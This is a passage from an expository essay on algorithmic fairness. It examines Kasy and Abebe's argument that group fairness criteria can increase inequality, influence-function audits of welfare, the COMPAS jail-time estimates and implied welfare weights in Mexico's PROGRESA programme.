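| Two in group 0 with merit 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two in group 0 with merit 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One in group 1 with merit 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One in group 1 with merit 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One in group 1 with merit 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One in group 1 with merit 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 1.23 | 1.61 | 0.75 |

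At a cost of 0.7, all the extra inequality is within group 0, whose members used to have outcomes of 2 or 3 and now have 1 or 3. The gap between the groups' averages stays at 0.25 but now favours group 1. An auditor who compared only the size of that gap would miss the increase in inequality.

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) tries to repair the criteria with a framework based on how much people benefit from decisions, which includes the standard group criteria as special cases. Comparing groups' average benefits could detect the harm in the subsidy example, where the gap in average outcomes doubled, but it would miss inequality within each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which also extends the criteria to average utilities, acknowledges that it keeps some of the basic assumptions of group fairness.

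The example is weaker as a case against fairness criteria in general. Before the mandate, the employer hired everyone with a merit of at least 1, whatever their group, and so treated people of equal merit equally. Afterwards, it hires a person with a merit of 1 from group 1 and rejects two people with the same merit from group 0. The mandate therefore breaks the principle of equal treatment for equal merit, which Kasy and Abebe attribute to most of the criteria. The cause is a known defect of predictive parity, which compares average merit instead of the merit of the last person hired.

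A slightly lower cost also reverses the result. The employer can also comply by hiring the person with a merit of 0, so that both groups average 1.5. Rejecting the two people with a merit of 1 loses a profit of 2(1 − c), and hiring the unproductive person loses c. The first loss is smaller only if c is above 2/3. At a cost of 0.7, the losses are 0.6 and 0.7, so the employer rejects two people. At 0.5, they are 1 and 0.5, so it hires everyone. The variance then falls from 1.23 to 0.75, so the same mandate reduces inequality and gives the worst-off applicant a job.

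The three examples prove that satisfying a fairness criterion can increase inequality. Because Kasy and Abebe chose the populations and costs, the examples cannot show how often this happens, or whether it is more common than the opposite.

### How closely lost profit limits unfairness

Observation 1 concerns an employer with perfect foresight, which no employer has. In the 2024 review, Kasy tries to extend the argument to employers who predict well but imperfectly. Merit is again binary. An employer who knew everyone's merit would set W = M, and the profit that a real employer loses by comparison is its *regret*, R:

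R = (1 − c) × (share productive but rejected) + c × (share unproductive but hired)

Both shares are out of all applicants. Kasy's Proposition 2 states that the gap between two groups' true positive rates can be no larger than

R / min(c, 1 − c) × [1/P(A = 1, M = 1) + 1/P(A = 0, M = 1)]

where P(A = 1, M = 1) is the share of all applicants who are productive members of group 1. Replacing M = 1 with M = 0 gives a bound on the gap in false positive rates. Replacing it with W = 1 gives a bound on the gap in average merit that predictive parity compares.

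The proof has three steps. First, every mistake costs the employer at least min(c, 1 − c), so dividing R by that amount gives an upper limit on the share of applicants the employer misjudged. Second, mistakes about productive members of one group cannot outnumber all mistakes, so dividing that limit by their share of applicants gives an upper limit on their error rate. Third, the difference between two error rates cannot exceed their sum, so the gaps must shrink if regret shrinks towards zero. Kasy takes this to show that the criteria and profit maximisation converge, and that both remain in conflict with social welfare.

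The bound is correct but very loose. The employer in the earlier hiring table has 200 applicants and makes 40 mistakes, 14 about productive people it rejected and 26 about unproductive people it hired. With a cost of 0.5, R is 0.1, and R divided by 0.5 is 0.2. Productive members of group 1 make up a tenth of all applicants, and productive members of group 0 make up a quarter, so the bound is

0.2 × (1/0.1 + 1/0.25) = 0.2 × 14 = 2.8

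A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 2.8 is uninformative. The actual gap is zero. For predictive parity, the bound is 2.05 and the actual gap is 0.3. The bound is also uninformative for the true-positive gap of COMPAS's higher-risk label. If the two kinds of error were weighted equally, it would be about 3.4, while the actual gap is about 0.2.

To guarantee a true-positive gap below 0.1 with these applicants, the employer would have to misjudge fewer than 0.7 per cent of them, or at most one in 200. The bound is loose partly because of the last step of the proof. The difference between two error rates cannot exceed the larger one, and using that fact lowers the bound from 2.8 to 2, which is still uninformative.

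A more important limitation is that regret compares the employer with someone who knows everyone's merit, while a real employer can only make the best decision from its data. The employer in the table sees a certificate and perhaps the applicant's group. At a cost of 0.5, its rule maximises the profit it can earn with this information, yet the rule violates predictive parity by 0.3 and demographic parity by 18 percentage points. Maximising profit therefore does not bring an employer close to satisfying the criteria unless the employer can also predict merit almost perfectly.

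The distinction matters because employers lose profit for several reasons. Kasy discusses bad measures of merit, selective records and small samples. For a prediction m̂(x) that an algorithm has learned from past records, statisticians split the average squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = Var(M | X = x) + Var(m̂(x)) + (bias of m̂(x))²

The last two parts arise because the employer learns from limited data, and it can reduce them by collecting more records. The first part is the variation in merit among people who look identical to the employer, which the employer can reduce only by observing new features. All the regret in the hiring table comes from this variation.

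Kasy also warns against confusing the "bias" in this formula with unfairness. A forecast has no statistical bias if it is right on average for people with given features. A lender whose forecasts are unbiased in this sense for every kind of applicant could still refuse far more loans to a group with less wealth. Proposition 2 connects a firm's errors to gaps between groups, but correcting the errors does not change the difference in wealth.

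### Equal treatment and equal welfare

Proposition 2 gives no bound for demographic parity. With perfect foresight, the employer would hire half of group 0 and a fifth of group 1 from the applicants in the hiring table. It could achieve demographic parity without rejecting any productive applicant by also hiring 30 of the 80 unproductive people in group 1, but the false positive rates would then be 37.5 per cent in group 1 and zero in group 0. Kasy notes that such a policy might compensate for a historical injustice that caused the difference in merit.

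Kasy places demographic parity between merit-based criteria and equality of welfare. Equal treatment does not produce equal outcomes if people start from unequal positions. In Kasy's example, a job adds 1 to anyone's outcome, but members of group 1 start 1 below everyone else. Hiring half of each group leaves the gap between the groups unchanged.

The example also shows how far an employer might have to go to equalise welfare. To close the gap through hiring, it would have to employ everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Even if the disadvantage were 0.2, the hiring rates would have to differ by 20 percentage points. Few people would want a single firm to do this, and maximising a weighted social welfare function would not always require it, because members of group 0 also lose when they are turned away. Kasy's objection to demographic parity is a persuasive reason to measure outcomes,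 but it does not establish that each employer should equalise them.

### Criteria as diagnostics

Another reply is that the objections apply to criteria used as goals, and that an auditor can instead use them as signs that a system needs investigating. In the mandate example, the auditor would notice that average merit among those hired was 1.5 in one group and 2 in the other. The auditor would then find that the employer hired everyone with a merit of at least 1, and could end the investigation. The harm in that example came from a regulator who made the comparison a requirement.

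The problem is similar to what economists call *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) apply this idea to algorithms designed to predict as well as possible under a fairness constraint. Such an algorithm meets the constraint in whatever way least reduces its performance. At a cost of 0.7, that meant turning away two productive people, which the regulator presumably did not want.

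Using the criteria as diagnostics fits much of the evidence. Observation 1 supports this use, because a violation of predictive parity points to prejudice, badly measured merit or imperfect prediction, each with a different remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues used a gap in illness between patients with equal scores to trace the hospital algorithm's fault to its target, without having to define justice as equal illness at every score.

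A diagnostic can also raise false alarms. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) identifies deep statistical limitations in the formal definitions, while calling it understandable to read a difference in error rates as a sign of a badly designed algorithm or bad training data. In Hedden's example of two rooms of coins, the predictions were as good as they could be, but their error rates still differed between the rooms. An auditor therefore needs other evidence, such as how the institution chose its target and what data it left out.

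Missed harms are a more serious problem for this reply. After the employer in the first example bought its test, an auditor checking predictive parity and both error rates would have found nothing to investigate, although 60 people had lost their jobs. Checking demographic parity would not have revealed the harm in the subsidy example either. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the whole debate about making algorithms fair is misplaced, because the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Narayanan wants researchers to study an algorithm in its organisational and political setting. If Narayanan is right, an auditor should take very little reassurance from an algorithm meeting these fairness criteria.

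### Discrimination as a wrong of its own

A different defence of the criteria is that discrimination wrongs people even when it does not increase inequality. Suppose Amina and Tom are equally productive and apply for the same job. Amina has £50,000 in savings and Tom has none. A prejudiced employer rejects Amina because of her race and hires Tom. If welfare depends only on money, and an extra pound counts for more to a poorer person, the employer has chosen the better outcome. Most people would still say the employer wronged Amina.

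The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. Amina's complaint is comparative, since she objects that the employer treated her worse than Tom for a bad reason. A prisoner held in a filthy cell has a non-comparative complaint, which would be just as strong if every other cell were equally filthy. Unlike a measure of income inequality, criteria that compare people of equal merit are at least meant to capture complaints like Amina's.

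Kasy's partial answer is that a social welfare function can include the principle that race, gender or parental status should not determine how well someone's life goes. Y can include status as well as income, so that the insult to Amina counts. But that principle concerns how people's lives turn out, and Amina's race might have little effect on how hers does if she soon finds another job. A welfare function could give the insult enough weight to change the verdict, but whoever chose that weight would already have decided that discrimination matters in itself.

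Some philosophers think the wrong lies in how people relate to each other, a view known as relational equality that creates difficulties for both sides. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) applies this view to hiring and argues that an employer who treats everyone equally badly satisfies group fairness. Suppose a firm makes every applicant submit to a humiliating interview. Neither a fairness criterion that compares groups nor the variance of outcomes would detect it, because everyone suffers the same loss. A welfare function would register the loss as a lower level of well-being, but would not capture the firm's power to impose it.

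Kasy thinks researchers should keep studying bias. The 2024 review distinguishes two reasons for doing so. The first, which Kasy rejects, is the view that inequality caused by bias is less legitimate than other inequality. The second is that reducing unequal welfare requires knowing its causes, and bias may be one of them. Only evidence can settle how large a cause it is, but Kasy does not expect it to be a central source of racial inequality where firms maximise profit and predict well.

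That expectation relies on firms predicting well enough for Proposition 2 to apply, and the hiring table and COMPAS are both far from that point. The evidence from New York also counts against it for courts, since judges there released equally risky defendants at rates that differed by race. But Kasy's broader point, that even unbiased algorithms can widen inequality, does not depend on the proposition. Kasy lists several ways this could happen. A social network that recommends new contacts based on existing ones favours people who are already well connected, and can become more racially segregated. If women and minorities find it harder to move for work, an algorithm that sets wages may learn that it can offer them less. People who hire may also adjust their idea of merit to suit the candidate they already prefer.

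In the wage example, the firm may be predicting correctly and earning more as a result, in which case it does not discriminate by Becker's measure. Kasy's approach at least directs a researcher to the lower wages. But under this approach, whether Amina has a complaint depends on how her rejection affected inequality. People who think she has one regardless will want to keep some test of equal treatment alongside any measure of welfare.

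## From 2021: measuring an algorithm's effect on inequality

Anyone who wants to judge an algorithm by its effect on welfare has to estimate how people's lives would differ under a different algorithm. Kasy and Abebe propose an audit that compares the existing algorithm with a possible replacement and estimates how the switch would change a measure of inequality or welfare. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers use similar calculations to estimate what a wage distribution would have been under different conditions.

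### Choosing the outcome, the measure and the population

The auditor begins by making value judgements, which cannot be derived from data. One is the choice of outcome Y, such as income, education or days in jail. If the outcome is not recorded, economists can instead use the amount of money that would leave a person as well off as the treatment would.

The auditor also has to choose a measure of how Y is spread across people, such as the variance, the average of the square root of Y, or the gap between two groups' averages. By default, Kasy and Abebe report the effect on every percentile, because this describes the whole distribution.

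The remaining choice is which population to measure inequality in, and it can reverse the result. Suppose half the applicants for a job have an income of 0 and half have an income of 2, while the national average is 5. An employer hires someone with an income of 2, which raises it to 4. This moves the person further from the applicants' average of 1, so inequality among applicants rises. It also moves them closer to the national average, so inequality in the country falls. Kasy and Abebe expect that the relevant population will often be much larger than the group of people an algorithm makes decisions about.

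### Influence functions

An *influence function* gives the effect on a statistic of slightly increasing the share of people who have a particular outcome y. For the variance, it is

IF(y) = (y − average)² − variance

Suppose half of a population has an income of 0 and the other half 10. The average is 5 and the variance is 25, so IF(0) and IF(10) are both 0. IF(2) is 9 − 25 = −16, and IF(12) is 49 − 25 = 24.

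To estimate the effect of a change in some people's incomes, the auditor subtracts the influence function at the old income from its value at the new one, then multiplies by the share of people affected. Raising 1 per cent of the population from 0 to 2 changes the variance by about

0.01 × (−16 − 0) = −0.16

Raising 1 per cent from 10 to 12 changes it by about

0.01 × (24 − 0) = +0.24

A full recalculation gives a variance of 24.8396 in the first case and 25.2396 in the second, so the exact changes are −0.1604 and +0.2396. Each estimate is off by 0.0004, the square of the 0.02 rise in average income that it ignores. The error grows quickly as more people are affected. If everyone with an income of 0 moved up to 2, the estimated change would be −8, but the variance would fall by 9, to 16.

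Welfare weights are accurate only when each person's gain is small. When inequality is measured by the variance, a small gain to someone with an income of 0 has a weight of −10. Applying that weight to a gain of 2 would give −0.20 instead of −0.16. An influence function remains accurate for large gains, as long as only a small share of the population receives them.

| Measure | Influence function at y | Weight on a small gain |
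|---|---|---|
| Average of Y | y − average | 1 |
| Variance of Y | (y − average)² − variance | 2(y − average) |
| Average of Y^γ/γ | y^γ/γ − its average | y^(γ−1) |
| Group 1's average minus group 0's | y/(group's share of the population), with a minus sign for group 0, less the gap | 1/(group's share), with a minus sign for group 0 |

The variance puts a positive weight on gains to anyone above the average, so a raise from 10 to 12 increases measured inequality even though nobody loses. Both raises would be improvements under the average square root of income, which would rise by 0.014 if 1 per cent of people moved from 0 to 2 and by 0.003 if they moved from 10 to 12. These figures are exact because the influence function involves no approximation when the measure is an average of some function of Y.

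A reform, by contrast, changes a percentile only by moving people across it. Suppose a tenth of people earn less than £12,000 and another 1 per cent earn between £12,000 and £12,500. If a reform lifts 0.5 per cent of the population from well below £12,000 to well above it, the tenth percentile rises by about £250.

### From one person to a whole algorithm

The auditor calculates the influence function for each person's recorded outcome and then treats the result as if it were an outcome itself. The next step is to estimate how the treatment affects it among people with features x:

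n(x) = E[IF(Y1) − IF(Y0) | X = x]

Since each person's outcome is observed either with treatment or without it, the auditor compares treated and untreated people with the same features. This requires outcomes for people the institution turned away. An employer rarely knows what rejected applicants later earned, but tax records might show it. The auditor does not need to know anyone's merit, so this part of the audit avoids the selective labels problem.

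Let Δw(x) be the chance of treatment under the new algorithm minus the chance under the old one. The estimated change in the measure is

α × average of [Δw(x) × n(x)]

The average covers the people in the data, and α is the share of the whole population that the algorithm makes decisions about.

Suppose a government plans a training course for the population in which half have an income of 0 and half have 10. A pilot that assigned places by lottery showed that the course raises the income of anyone who takes it by 2. Four per cent of the population apply, half of them from each income level. One algorithm favours applicants in need and gives places to 75 per cent of applicants with no income and 25 per cent of the others. Another selects on exam marks and reverses those percentages. The calculation below uses no course as the baseline.

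| Algorithm | Average of Δw × n | Estimated change in variance | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours need | (0.75 × −16 + 0.25 × 24)/2 = −3 | −0.12 | −0.1216 |
| Favours exam marks | (0.25 × −16 + 0.75 × 24)/2 = 7 | +0.28 | +0.2784 |

Both algorithms fill the same number of places and raise average income by the same amount. They differ only in whom they select, which determines whether the course reduces or increases inequality.

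### Where profit, fairness and equality conflict

Kasy and Abebe's Proposition 1 puts the effect on inequality beside the effects on profit and fairness. Suppose an employer changes its chance of hiring people with features x by a small amount dw(x). Let μ be profit per applicant, π the difference between the groups in average merit among those hired, and ν the measure of inequality or welfare. Then

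change in μ = average of [dw(x) × l(x)]

change in π = average of [dw(x) × p(x)]

change in ν = average of [dw(x) × n(x)]

The term l(x) is m(x) − c, the expected profit from hiring someone with those features, and n(x) is the effect on the influence function. For a member of group 1,

p(x) = [m(x) − average merit of group 1's hires] / (group 1's hires as a share of all applicants)

For a member of group 0, the expression uses group 0's figures and has a minus sign in front. The formula takes this form because hiring someone less productive than a group's existing hires lowers their average productivity, and lowers it more when there are fewer hires.

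The hiring example with certificates shows how to use the proposition. The employer hires 50 of the 100 applicants from group 0 and 32 of the 100 from group 1. Average merit among those hired is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, so π is −0.3. Let the cost c be 0.4. Suppose a job raises a person's outcome from 2 to 3 in group 0 and from 1 to 2 in group 1, and ν is the average square root of Y. The table gives the three terms for the applicants the employer currently rejects.

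| Rejected applicants | Profit, l | Fairness gap, p | Welfare, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, no certificate | −0.20 | +2.40 | +0.32 |
| Group 1, no certificate | −0.34 | −2.76 | +0.41 |

Hiring two more people means hiring an extra 1 per cent of the applicants, so each figure must be multiplied by 0.01. If the two come from group 1, welfare rises the most, but π moves from −0.30 to about −0.33, further from parity. If they come from group 0, welfare rises less and π moves to about −0.28. Welfare and predictive parity therefore conflict over whether to hire group 1 applicants without certificates. The employer's profit falls in both cases.

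Kasy and Abebe also use the proposition to find the most profitable policy that satisfies predictive parity. The employer should hire anyone for whom l(x) is above λp(x), where λ is the same for every applicant and is set so that π is zero. In the example, an employer that has to hire from both groups would satisfy predictive parity most profitably by hiring all 100 members of group 0, whose average merit is 0.5, and still only 32 of the 100 members of group 1.

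Sometimes the objectives barely conflict. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) studied risk scores and pretrial cases in Broward County from 2013 to 2016. Adding data on defendants' neighbourhoods improved the predictions negligibly but substantially widened the racial and economic gaps in scores and false positive rates. A court could therefore leave out the neighbourhood data and lose almost no accuracy. Jabri's results concern scores and errors, so they do not establish how much the change would reduce anyone's time in jail.

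### Jail time in Broward County

Kasy and Abebe estimated time in jail using the COMPAS records that ProPublica obtained. In their analysis, W is 1 if a defendant's score is above 4, M is reoffending within two years, and Y is the number of days in jail. The features X are race, sex, age, the degree of the charge, the number of earlier offences, and the numbers of juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other juvenile offences.

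They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In the scenario they call affirmative action, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every White defendant's by one. In the perfect-prediction scenario, they gave a 10 to everyone who went on to reoffend and a 1 to everyone else.

Kasy and Abebe used a *causal forest* to estimate how the scores affect jail time. This machine-learning method builds many decision trees and combines their estimates. Each tree divides people by their features into groups where the treatment seems to have different effects. They then used the estimates to calculate a jail time for each defendant in each scenario.

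| Quantity | Affirmative action | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with a score above 4 | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants with a score above 4 | 47% | 35% | 40% |
| Reoffending rate of Black defendants above 4 | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Reoffending rate of White defendants above 4 | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean jail time, Black defendants (days) | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
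| Mean jail time, White defendants (days) | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Gap in mean jail time (days) | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| All defendants with a score above 4 | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Mean jail time, all defendants (days) | 44.2 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| Interquartile range of jail time (days) | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |
| Standard deviation of log jail time | 1.81 | 1.89 | 2.10 |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. From left to right, the gap in reoffending rates among defendants with high scores shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to zero, so the scores come closer to predictive parity. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality rises at each step, both between and within racial groups.

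Their figures support only part of this claim. Moving from affirmative action to the actual scores nearly doubles the racial gap in jail time, from 12.2 to 23.5 days. Moving from the actual scores to perfect prediction reduces the gap slightly, to 23.0 days. The relative gap narrows much more, with Black defendants' mean jail time falling from 1.8 to 1.5 times that of White defendants. But this second step sharply increases the spread of jail time among all defendants.

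Kasy and Abebe report this spread only for all defendants together, so their claim about inequality within racial groups is an inference. The inference is reasonable at the second step, where the interquartile range more than doubles while the racial gap hardly changes. At the first step, the range grows by only 1.2 days, and the wider racial gap could account for all of that increase.

Another problem with the perfect-prediction scenario is that mean jail time rises from 43.6 to 56.7 days, although the share of defendants with a score above 4 hardly changes. Among Black defendants, this share falls by 7 percentage points, yet mean jail time rises by almost 13 days. In Kasy and Abebe's chart, the estimated effects of a high score are roughly 70 to 90 days for both races, so fewer high scores should have meant less time in jail.

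They do not explain the rise, but it probably occurs because the scenario uses only the most extreme scores. If the estimates depend on the score itself as well as on whether it is above 4, moving a reoffender from 6 to 10 adds jail time without changing W. The results would then combine the effects of better prediction and a harsher system. A comparison that held total jail time fixed could separate them.

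Calculating a jail time for each defendant can also distort the spread of jail times. Suppose a high score adds 160 days for half the defendants with certain features and nothing for the other half. Adding the average effect of 80 days to each of them gives the right mean but makes their jail times look more alike than they are. Estimating the effect on the influence function avoids this error, because the auditor applies the function to each person's actual jail time before averaging.

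### What the estimates assume

To interpret the difference between treated and untreated people as an effect of the treatment, an auditor has to assume that X includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Economists call this *conditional exogeneity*. In the slides for a 2021 talk, Kasy and Abebe describe the assumption in the COMPAS analysis as "Not credible, but useful for illustration", and Kasy keeps the remark in the 2026 lecture slides.

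Suppose 100 defendants have identical recorded features, but 50 are unemployed. The questionnaire behind the score covers work, so 40 of the unemployed defendants and 10 of the employed ones get a high score. Judges ignore the score and jail unemployed defendants for 60 days and employed ones for 20. Defendants with high scores therefore spend 52 days in jail on average, and the others spend 28. An analyst without data on the defendants' employment would conclude that a high score adds 24 days, when it adds none.

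Kasy notes in the 2024 review that the assumption holds automatically if an algorithm makes the decisions and the auditor has all the information it used. But the auditor also needs *overlap*, meaning that people with the same features must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. A fixed cut-off rules this out. If a lender approves everyone with a score above 600, it has no rejected applicants with a score of 650 to compare with its borrowers. *Chapter 4 HTE I*, a tutorial on methods such as causal forests, lists the same two conditions for using them on non-experimental data.

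These conditions conflict when an algorithm follows a fixed rule. If the auditor records every feature the algorithm used, there is no overlap. If the auditor leaves some out, there seems to be overlap, but only because of the missing features. This is probably what happens in the COMPAS analysis. Two defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record can have different scores because they gave different answers about housing or friends, and those answers may also be related to how long a judge would keep them in jail.

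The audit also assumes that treating one person does not affect anyone else. The training course would violate this assumption if its graduates took jobs from people who had not attended. Each graduate would gain 2, but someone else would lose income, and the estimated change in variance would not include that loss.

Finally, the influence function assumes a small change, unless the measure is an average. Replacing COMPAS with perfect prediction is not a small change for the defendants it covers. For measures that are averages of some function v(Y), Kasy's review gives a simpler method that works for changes of any size. The auditor predicts v(Y) for each person with and without the treatment, weights the two predictions by the new algorithm's probabilities of treating and not treating that person, and averages the results across people. This method still needs overlap and conditional exogeneity.

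### Interventions that target a gap

*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) drops the assumption that people do not affect each other. It builds on Kasy and Abebe's argument but considers a decision-maker who already wants to reduce inequality and has to choose where to act. Its method uses race to divide people into groups and measure the gap between them, but does not treat race as a cause, so it avoids the dispute over whether a person's race can be changed in a causal model.

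The hypothetical case uses data from 490 public schools in New York City in the 2017–18 school year. In it, the government can pay for calculus teachers at 100 of the schools, and the outcome is the share of students who take a college entrance exam. About 25 per cent of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students took the exam, compared with about 40 per cent of Asian students. Because students can attend classes at any of the five nearest schools, a new teacher at one school may help students at others.

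Bynum and colleagues measured disparity by adding up the differences in exam rates between seven racial and ethnic groups. They compared choosing schools to minimise this total with an earlier method that chooses them to maximise the number of students who take the exam. The table gives the percentage changes in exam rates that their model predicts.

| Goal | Black students | White students | Students of two or more races | All students | Disparity |
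|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No funding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.429 |
| Minimise disparity | +1.76 | +0.42 | −1.35 | +0.66 | 1.386 |
| Minimise disparity without harming any group | +1.78 | +0.74 | 0 | +0.85 | 1.394 |
| Maximise exam-taking | +1.21 | +1.48 | +0.47 | +0.97 | 1.435 |

Maximising the total helped every group but made the disparity slightly worse than doing nothing. Minimising the disparity lowered the exam rate for students of two or more races. Adding a rule against harming any group prevented this and reduced the disparity almost as much. The best choice of schools reduced the disparity by only 3 per cent. The chosen schools also changed when Bynum and colleagues divided students by both race and gender, so the choice of groups to compare affects who gets the money.

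These numbers depend on a model of how calculus teachers affect exam-taking, which Bynum and colleagues fitted to existing differences between schools. They present it as a demonstration and leave a full check of its sensitivity to later work. Schools that already teach calculus may also differ in ways the data don't record, so unrecorded causes are a concern here, as they are in the COMPAS analysis.

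### Evidence from algorithms in use

An institution can remove much of this doubt by introducing an algorithm in a way that lets researchers measure its effects. If a lender approved a random 5 per cent of the applicants it would normally reject, and rejected a random 5 per cent of those it would normally approve, then among applicants with the same features, some would be approved and others rejected by chance. This would provide both overlap and conditional exogeneity. Kasy and Abebe mention two existing sources of such data: A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, and *bandit* algorithms, which vary their decisions to learn from the results.

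A court could randomly choose the cases in which judges see a risk score, though it could not reasonably jail people at random. Researchers would then learn how showing the score affects jail time, and their estimate would include the cases in which judges disregard it.

Researchers can sometimes use staggered introduction when a lottery is impossible. If a state's courts adopt a score in different years, researchers can compare the change in jail time at courts that have adopted it with the change over the same period at courts that have not. Trends that affect every court equally cancel out. The comparison would be misleading if the early adopters were already jailing fewer people each year for some other reason.

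Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that suddenly introduced a risk-score policy. They compared defendants booked just before the policy began with those booked just after, who should be similar in other respects. This design measures the effect of the policy as a whole when it starts, but not its effect after judges have used the scores for several years.

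No later application of Kasy and Abebe's full audit to a deployed system is known, and Kasy's 2026 slides still use the COMPAS illustration. The closest evidence comes from studies that address the same question with other methods. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) studied algorithms that flag Wikipedia edits for moderators to check. They found that introducing these algorithms could make outcomes less biased overall, even though the algorithms themselves were biased. An audit of the predictions alone would have missed this improvement. Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu later replicated much of this work and found that the effect might also depend on differences between Wikipedia communities.

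Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, returned to Broward County and used more than ten thousand court records to compare how often judges included confinement in a sentence before and after the county introduced COMPAS. People whom COMPAS rated as low risk were much less likely to be confined than similar people had been before, and those it rated as high risk were much more likely to be. Overall, confinement became less common for both Black and White people, but the gap between them widened. The estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two periods.

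Auditors using different measures would judge this result differently. Suppose the confinement rate fell from 40 to 35 per cent for Black people and from 30 to 20 per cent for White people. An auditor who measured the racial gap would report that it had grown from 10 to 15 percentage points. One who measured average welfare, counting only the effect on defendants, would report an improvement for both groups.

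## From 2021: asking who chooses the objective

Fairness criteria and measures of inequality both compare the people an algorithm makes decisions about. An auditor can use them to find that COMPAS widened a racial gap in confinement, but not to learn why the county chose to predict reoffending. Kasy and Abebe's second alternative to fairness therefore concerns power. They want researchers to ask "who gets to do the treating".

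In the hiring model, this means asking who controls the applicant data X and who picks the decision rule and its objective. Kasy and Abebe borrow from political economy the idea that ownership brings control as well as income. An employer that owns the data receives the profit and also decides that profit is the goal. Kasy and Abebe think such arrangements result from history and political choices, so a society could choose others.

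### Welfare weights in reverse

The social planner in the economic models of 2018 states welfare weights openly and derives a decision rule from them. Kasy and Abebe reverse the calculation by taking an existing rule and looking for its *implied welfare weights*, the weights under which that rule would be best.

Let τ(x) be the average effect of the treatment, Y1 − Y0, on people with features x, and let ω(x) be their welfare weight. A planner who pays c for each treatment wants to make

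E[w(X)(ω(X)·τ(X) − c)]

as large as possible. Treating a person with features x adds ω(x)·τ(x) − c, so the planner treats people for whom this is positive and nobody for whom it is negative. If the treatment helps people, τ(x) is above zero, and dividing by it gives the weights that fit a given rule:

ω(x) ≥ c/τ(x) if the rule treats everyone with features x

ω(x) ≤ c/τ(x) if it treats none of them

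ω(x) = c/τ(x) if it treats some of them by lottery

Suppose a treatment costs 1, raises the outcome of type a by 2 and raises the outcome of type b by 0.5. A planner with equal weights of 1 would treat only a. If an agency treats only b, its weight on b must be at least 1/0.5 = 2 and its weight on a at most 1/2 = 0.5. The agency acts as if a gain to b mattered at least four times as much as an equal gain to a. This ratio holds even if nobody knows the cost, as long as the cost is the same for both types.

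The opposite rule is much less informative. If the agency treats only a, that choice is consistent with equal weights, but also with weights of 0.6 on a and 1.8 on b, which favour b by three to one. An agency that treats the people who gain most may therefore still put more weight on other people.

Analysts must also apply the conditions carefully when the treatment is harmful, as detention is. Then τ(x) is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequalities, and if the cost c is positive, only a negative weight could justify detaining anyone. That weight would imply that the court wants defendants to suffer, which would be an odd conclusion. Detention may instead benefit people the calculation leaves out, such as possible victims of crime, and the analyst should subtract their gain from c.

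### The ranking of poor households in Mexico

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, applied the same idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997. It paid families an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, on condition of regular doctor's visits or school attendance. Within each poor community, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, occupation and housing materials. Björkegren and colleagues asked whether some households ranked highest because they would benefit more or because the government gave their welfare more weight.

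The programme's introduction allowed them to measure the benefits. Of 506 villages, the administrators randomly chose 320 to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Among eligible households, the transfers raised consumption by about 16 per cent on average and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but hardly changed school attendance. From these data, the researchers predicted how much each kind of household would benefit. They then modelled the value of paying household i as

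ω(x) × [1 + β1·(change in log consumption) + β2·(change in sick days) + β3·(change in missed school days)]

The 1 stands for the value of making the payment, whatever its effects. Using the ranking of 7,767 households with children, they searched for the values of ω and β that made the observed order most likely, allowing for random errors in each household's place.

A ranking alone cannot separate the weight given to a household from the value of its benefits. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assumed that some details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affect how much it benefits but give officials no reason to favour it. If two households differ only in such details and the score tends to favour the one whose consumption would rise more, consumption must have some positive value in the ranking. Once the value of the benefits is known, the remaining differences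 in rank indicate the weights.

The score ranked indigenous households well above others with similar characteristics. But indigenous households also gained much more from the payments, and equal weights would have placed them far higher still, so their implied weight was lower than that of other households. The table shows the estimated weights as percentage differences. It also includes a revised score from 2003 and the preferences of Mexican residents, whom the researchers surveyed in 2023.

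| Difference between households | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −16% | +6% | +7% |
| Twice the income | −12% | −5% | −5% |
| One more member | +11% | +9% | +2% |
| Head ten years older | −15% | −1% | +4% |
| Head finished middle school | −52% | −34% | −6% |

The negative weight on indigenous households depends on modeling choices. It turns positive if the model measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if it uses only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases, though, the weight is still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking would suggest.

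Björkegren and colleagues also calculated which households would have had priority under other goals. Policy documents named both education and poverty relief as aims, but a government that cared only about school attendance would have put richer and smaller households first. People could debate what the programme should achieve, and how much weight each goal should get, before arguing about who should be eligible.

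### Whether implied weights measure power

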